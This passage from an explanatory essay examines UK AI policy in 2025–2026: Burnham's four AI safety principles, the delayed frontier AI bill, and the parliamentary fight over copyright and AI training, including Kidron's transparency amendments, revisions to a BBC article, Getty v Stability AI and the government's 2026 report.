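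Neither half of this argument is convincing. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law": a developer may train a model on its own or licensed material, and one that copies other people's work without permission is more likely to be sued than prosecuted. Narayan's colleagues were also spending heavily to end the shortage of computing power that his argument relied on. In any case, a barrier to building models in Britain doesn't protect the country from models built in California, which British companies and public bodies use every day.

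Burnham took the risks more seriously. On 30 November he appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair other Commons committees, a few days after a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he thought AI tools had probably made possible. More AI-assisted attacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre that month than in the previous six months combined, he said. He wanted a "new conversation" about AI and offered four principles for it, which Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, transcribed:

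- People must be able to control AI at every level, tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers must be open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage the risks.
- AI should be a force for good, with powerful models kept away from people who would misuse them.

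The second and third principles resemble the code Kyle had described in February 2024, which included shared test data and independent oversight. Kyle had wanted to make both compulsory. Burnham instead "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The institute would publish proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami, and Burnham hoped to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. At home he set up a cabinet committee on AI and promised to pass a cyber security bill. That bill would toughen the rules for the targets of attacks, such as essential services, data centres and IT providers, so it would not replace a law on the developers of frontier models.

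The next day, the broadcaster Shehab Khan said, "Principles are not laws." In *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, Khan (2026) recalled that only weeks earlier the government had refused to commit to either an AI bill or an AI regulator.

### Should Britain have waited?

Ministers' main public reason for the delay in 2025 was that a broader bill would be better. This made some sense, because a law covering only large language models could soon be out of date. But combining AI safety with copyright meant that Parliament could not settle one without the other, and copyright was the most bitter argument in British technology policy. Kendall then decided to do without the broader bill, which removed the justification for the delay.

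Investment probably mattered too. Labour was courting American companies for data centres and partnerships, and Vance had made it plain that his government opposed foreign rules for them. A law on a "handful of companies" would have applied mostly to American ones. However, several of those companies had already promised in South Korea to adopt safety frameworks, so a legal duty to do the same would have added little to their obligations if they intended to keep that promise. Other parts of Kyle's code, such as notifying ministers before building a powerful system, would have been a greater burden.

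Lewis Silkin described the delay as a strategic decision to align with the United States, but warned that American policy was moving fast and that Britain's position might change again. His warning had proved sound by November 2026, when Burnham was telling MPs that the world lacked "guardrails, to use President Trump's phrase". Fear of offending Washington is therefore a weaker reason to hold back than it was in early 2025.

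The argument for Burnham's international approach is better. The leading models come from abroad, and a company that disliked a British law could release its products late in Britain or not at all, so a G20 agreement would achieve more than a law in one country. But Britain could pursue both, and passing its own law first would give it something concrete to show the other countries. The Bletchley and South Korean summits produced statements and voluntary promises, and the Manchester Compact could easily end the same way.

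The case for acting depends on what happens when a company refuses. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP whose committee had proposed similar principles two weeks earlier, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published on how the company used AI to keep AI safe. He asked whether the companies would really accept the four principles. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to the companies, including Anthropic, and that some in the industry now thought governments had to intervene. This was encouraging but did not answer Byrne's question, because a company can favour intervention in general and still resist a particular demand for its data.

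Kleinman had been similarly wary of companies that said they welcomed rules at a Chatham House talk three years earlier. Labour's bill did not exist then, and she does not appear to have published an explanation of its delay.

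## The dispute over copyright and AI training

Kleinman wrote under her own name about copyright, which ministers wanted to combine with AI safety in a single broad bill. The dispute was over whether companies could train AI models on books, songs, pictures and journalism without asking the copyright holders.

### Why training raises a copyright question

Copyright lets the owner of a work control who may copy it. It protects the way an author expresses something, but not the facts she reports. To train a chatbot or an image generator, a developer collects billions of texts or pictures, often using crawlers, which are programs that download web pages automatically. The developer then runs them through a neural network, which adjusts itself to the patterns in them. The finished model may contain no recognisable copy of a particular novel, but the developer has probably copied the novel in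 the process, and needs either the owner's permission or a legal exception to do so. The applicable law is usually that of the place where the training happens, according to Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright*.

Britain's copyright exception for text and data mining lets software copy and analyse works without the owner's permission, but only for non-commercial research by people who already have lawful access. The Conservatives proposed in 2022 to extend it to any purpose, then dropped the idea after rights holders objected. They then tried to get the two sides to agree a voluntary code, but the talks broke down, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

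Labour opened a consultation on 17 December 2024 with four options: leave the law alone, require licences in all cases, create a broad exception, or create an exception with an opt-out. Ministers preferred the last. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consultation copyright AI and the proposed opt out model* (2024) explained that companies would be able to train commercial models on any work they could lawfully access unless its owner had "reserved" their rights, and would have to be more open about what they used. Owners, rather than developers, would have had to act, so a photographer who had never heard of the scheme would have been unable to object to a company training on her pictures.

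The European Union already had a similar exception, and its courts have struggled to decide what counts as opting out. Clifford Chance describes a Dutch case in which a website had blocked certain well-known AI crawlers by name, but the court held that this was not a general reservation of rights. Appeal courts in Hamburg and Denmark decided that a notice in ordinary language was not enough either, because an automated scraper could not act on it, although the Hamburg court was judging by the technology of 2021. If companies with lawyers can get this wrong, session musicians seem unlikely to get it right. Lord Cashman, a former actor, told peers he could not imagine jobbing performers and writers policing the internet to find out who was using their work.

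### The data bill and Kidron's amendments

The Data (Use and Access) Bill was a separate measure that dealt with matters such as digital identity checks, NHS data and a map of underground pipes and cables. Britain needed it to keep personal data flowing from the EU. The Conservatives had drafted most of it, and it did not originally mention copyright, according to the minister Chris Bryant in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]*, part of the official record of Parliament.

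Beeban Kidron, a film director and crossbench peer, saw the bill as a chance to make AI companies disclose what they trained on. Copyright owners can't easily sue or sell a licence if they don't know who has used their work. Peers first backed a full, enforceable transparency regime, which the government removed in the Commons. On 12 May 2025 peers restored a version of it by a majority of 147. MPs removed it two days later, citing financial privilege, the Commons' right to the final say on public money.

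Kidron then proposed a weaker amendment, under which ministers would make regulations on transparency only after finishing the report on AI and copyright that the bill already required. The Lords passed it by 287 votes to 118, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *AI and copyright*, but MPs rejected this one too. Parliamentarians call this back-and-forth between the two Houses ping-pong.

Her amendment of 2 June was weaker still. According to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025), it would have required the technology secretary to make a statement, within three months of the government's report, giving his view of the scale of copyright infringement by AI companies and the harm it did. He would also have had to publish a draft bill on transparency the same day, though Parliament would not have been obliged to pass it.

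Lord Knight, a Labour peer, told the Lords in May that the bill as written did the creative sector no active harm, but that the sector's trust had collapsed because the consultation "preferred the wrong option" (Hansard).

### Kleinman's article of 2 June

The BBC published Kleinman's article, "The AI copyright standoff continues - with no solution in sight", hours before that day's vote. She presented the dispute as a matter of balancing "two huge industries", technology and the creative sector, and wrote that "very human issues: jobs and creativity" were at its heart.

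Framing the dispute as one between two industries helped newcomers but oversimplified it. Kidron said that British AI companies had worked with her throughout, and feared that large American firms would shut them out by using without payment what small companies had to license. A Conservative former minister complained in the same debate that the government kept presenting a "binary choice between two competing sectors" (Hansard). Kleinman did quote Kidron on the danger to "nascent AI companies", but the quotation fits poorly with the rest of the article, which puts AI on one side and artists on the other.

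Her sourcing was stronger on the peers' side. A source "in the peers' camp" told her this was uncharted territory. She had also heard that the whole bill might be shelved, which was "unlikely but not impossible". She quoted Kidron and Elton John at some length. The government's case came from a departmental statement and Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister who had until recently run global affairs at Meta.

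Kleinman wrote that Peter Kyle seemed to have changed his views on copyright law. He had once said it was "very certain", but now called it "not fit for purpose". "Perhaps to an extent both those things are true," she added. Both can be true, because a law may clearly forbid unlicensed copying and still be of little use to an illustrator who can't find out who copied her work.

But she was probably describing a different change from the one that had upset people. A peer told the Lords that Kyle had changed his position by accepting that the law was very certain, and had then called it unfit for purpose. Accepting that the law was certain reversed the position in the consultation's ministerial foreword, which had called it uncertain. That claim had been part of the case for an exception, so withdrawing it was a real concession to the artists.

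Kleinman ended with "Two opposing positions, no obvious compromise", a professional judgement that BBC rules allow. It was sound on the substance, since ministers refused to put a transparency duty in the bill and Kidron kept asking for one. Kleinman was less fair in writing that neither side had shown "any sign of compromise", because each of Kidron's amendments had demanded less than the one before.

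The BBC had an interest in this dispute because it owns a huge archive of journalism and programmes, and would benefit from rules that made AI companies pay for such material. By April 2026 it had joined Sky News, the Financial Times, the Guardian and the Telegraph in SPUR, a coalition that wants shared technical standards and licensing terms for AI developers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Copyright owners v AI developers* (2026). Kleinman's article did not mention the BBC's position, and a sentence disclosing it would have been useful. Nothing in the article suggests that the BBC's interest shaped her account, and she put the argument about investment moving abroad near the end, where readers would remember it.

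### How the article changed

News Sniffer, a website that saves successive versions of news stories, recorded five changes to Kleinman's BBC article, originally headlined *The AI copyright standoff continues*. In the first version, Kleinman wrote that "the bill states" that developers should have access to all content unless its owners opt out. A later version, under the same headline, correctly attributed the idea to a government consultation.

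This matters because the first version misdescribed what peers were voting on. The bill left copyright law as it was, and the vote was on whether ministers should have to produce a plan for disclosure. Neither result would have adopted the opt-out or ruled it out, so a peer could consistently have opposed both the opt-out and Kidron's amendment. Someone who read the first version would have thought that the Lords were trying to stop an opt-out from becoming law, and that developers could start training on copyrighted work without permission if the bill passed without the amendment.

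The mistake was common. Bryant complained the following week that the Guardian had printed it and that a presenter on the BBC's *Today* programme had repeated it. The programme apologised. Ministers were partly responsible, because they had announced a preference for the opt-out while a data bill was going through Parliament. Baroness Jones told the Lords that her colleague Kyle regretted that the two had "collided".

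After the vote, the BBC gave the article a new headline, *Government AI copyright plan suffers fourth House of Lords defeat*. The revised article changed the number of dissenting peers from "nearly 300" to 242, the number who had just voted for Kidron's amendment, against 116. The earlier figure probably came from the 287 who had supported her in May. The article had first described Clegg as "broadly supportive of the bill" but now described him as supporting the government's plans on AI and copyright, which corrected another instance of the same confusion. The revision also removed the line about jobs and creativity.

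The timing of Kyle's proposed report to MPs also changed, from three months after the law came into force to within 15 months of the bill becoming law. The new figure was correct for the bill as it stood, because ministers had 12 months for their own report and Kidron's amendment allowed three more for the statement. But Jones had promised that afternoon to cut the 12 months to nine, so the limit would have been about a year.

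The last version still contained some errors. It said that Kyle would report on the effects of "the new law", when the amendment concerned the effects of copyright infringement, and it left out the draft bill, Kidron's most important request. It also still said that neither side had shown any sign of compromise, although Jones had by then offered a faster report covering two more topics, and a progress update. The new headline repeated some of the original confusion, because the Lords had defeated the government on transparency rather than on its "AI copyright plan".

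### Permission, geography and theft

Clegg argued that asking permission from every copyright holder would "kill the AI industry in this country". He had a practical point, because no company can negotiate separately with the owners of billions of works. But Kidron's amendment would not have required anyone to ask permission. British law already required permission for commercial copying, and the country still had an AI industry. Collective licences, in which one body sells rights on behalf of many owners, would also avoid most of the individual negotiations. Some companies were already paying for works. One peer told the Lords that they had bought one of his 20 books for about £3,000 and that he was keen to sell them the rest.

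The government's evidence did not support Clegg's certainty. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* found that the present rules were "potentially limiting growth" but that their effect on the economy was uncertain. Lord Vaizey, a former Conservative culture minister, had already told peers that he did not expect the creative industries to collapse without the amendment, or AI development to stop with it.

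Kleinman also reported the argument that if Britain made its material too hard to use, AI companies would train their models elsewhere and take jobs and investment with them. The legal part of this argument is correct. A developer that trains in California is generally subject to American copyright law. By 2026, two judges had accepted that training a general-purpose model could be "fair use" under that law, a flexible defence to infringement. A British ban on unlicensed training therefore does little to protect British novelists.

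Some AI companies and researchers told the government that the opt-out it preferred was stricter than the rules in other countries and would not make Britain competitive. This weakens the case for an opt-out, because ministers risked losing artists' trust for a scheme that might not have brought much AI training to Britain.

Kidron tried to get round the problem by applying her disclosure rules to any company with a significant number of British users, wherever it had trained its model. This was the best part of her amendment, because a company can move its servers more easily than it can give up a market. But the amendment would not have made training abroad unlawful under British law, so an author who learned that an American company had used her book might still have had to sue in America.

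The unsigned BBC report *Elton John brands government 'absolute losers' over AI copyright plans* quotes John as saying that ministers would be "committing theft, thievery on a high scale" if they let AI companies use artists' work without paying. Kidron called it "state sanctioned theft".

This charge is too simple as a matter of law. As Bryant pointed out, infringing copyright is mainly a civil wrong that the owner has to pursue in court. No British court had decided that training infringes copyright, and if Parliament created an exception, copying within it would be legal. The charge is stronger when applied to how some companies got their material. In one of the American cases, the judge accepted that Anthropic could train on books it had bought and scanned, but not that fair use covered books from pirate libraries. The company agreed to pay at least $1.5bn to settle.

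"Theft" also fairly describes the moral complaint that companies took work without paying and built products that compete with the people who made it. Kidron reminded peers that most of those people are freelancers, who depend on royalties for sick pay and pensions as well as income. Bryant's answer, that owners can go to court, does little for them unless companies disclose whose work they used.

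### The bill passes and Getty loses

MPs rejected Kidron's amendment the day after the Lords passed it, saying the statement she wanted was "unnecessary" (Hansard). The Lords defeated the government again on 4 June, but Kidron said she would accept whatever the Commons did next. MPs wrote Jones's concessions into the bill, and the Lords approved it on 11 June, according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *The Future of AI and Copyright Regulation in the UK*. Creators got an earlier report but no right to know who was using their work.

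During the debate on 2 June, Lord Liddle, one of the few Labour backbenchers to defend the government, told Kidron she had already won because no government could now ignore her concerns. She replied that winning would mean having one of her amendments in the bill.

No later article signed by Kleinman alone on the bill's passage, the court case that followed or the government's 2026 report has surfaced.

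Many people had hoped that *Getty Images v Stability AI* would decide whether training was lawful. Getty, a picture agency, accused Stability AI of using its photographs to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explained that Getty dropped this claim during the trial because the training had taken place outside Britain. The case illustrated the argument about geography, since even a large company with good lawyers could not get a British court to consider the training.

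Getty's fallback argument was that Stable Diffusion itself was an "infringing copy", which British law forbids importing or dealing in. The High Court rejected this on 4 November 2025, because the model did not store the photographs it had learned from and so could not be a copy of them. Tobitt (2025), in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*, reported that the ruling set no precedent on training. In December the judge let Getty appeal, and said that the meaning of "infringing copy" could have far-reaching consequences for AI models and software generally.

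### The opt-out loses its backing

On 18 March 2026, the deadline set by the compromise over the bill, the UK government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most of the 11,520 responses to its consultation rejected the opt-out. Many were based on template letters that campaigners had circulated, so the total is a poor measure of public opinion, but some technology companies also disliked the proposal. The opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward".

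Ministers did not choose a replacement for the policy they had preferred. They said there was no consensus, and that they would not change the law until they were confident that reform would help both the economy and creators. They also doubted how much investment reform would attract. They agreed that transparency could help copyright owners assert their rights, but offered only to develop best practice with industry. Kidron had therefore defeated the government's preferred policy without having a chance to vote on it, but had not secured the transparency measure that she had put to about five votes.

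Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee on communications, welcomed the retreat from a scheme she considered "unworkable" (Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026)). The government confirmed in its May reply to her committee that it had no current plans to amend copyright law, according to Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*. Labour had at first treated copyright law as an obstacle to growth, but by the autumn Narayan was citing it as a barrier to superintelligence.

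The work promised in March has been slow. In *AI and copyright* (2026), a House of Commons letter dated 13 October, the committee chair Caroline Dinenage asked which minister was now responsible for the subject, since Burnham's reorganisation of departments had left this unclear. She also asked when the government would open the consultation it had planned for the summer on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's face or voice.

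Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, companies that train AI models abroad could become liable for supplying them in Britain, which would help British artists more than any of Kidron's amendments. The judges can't rule on whether training in Britain is lawful, because Getty abandoned that claim.
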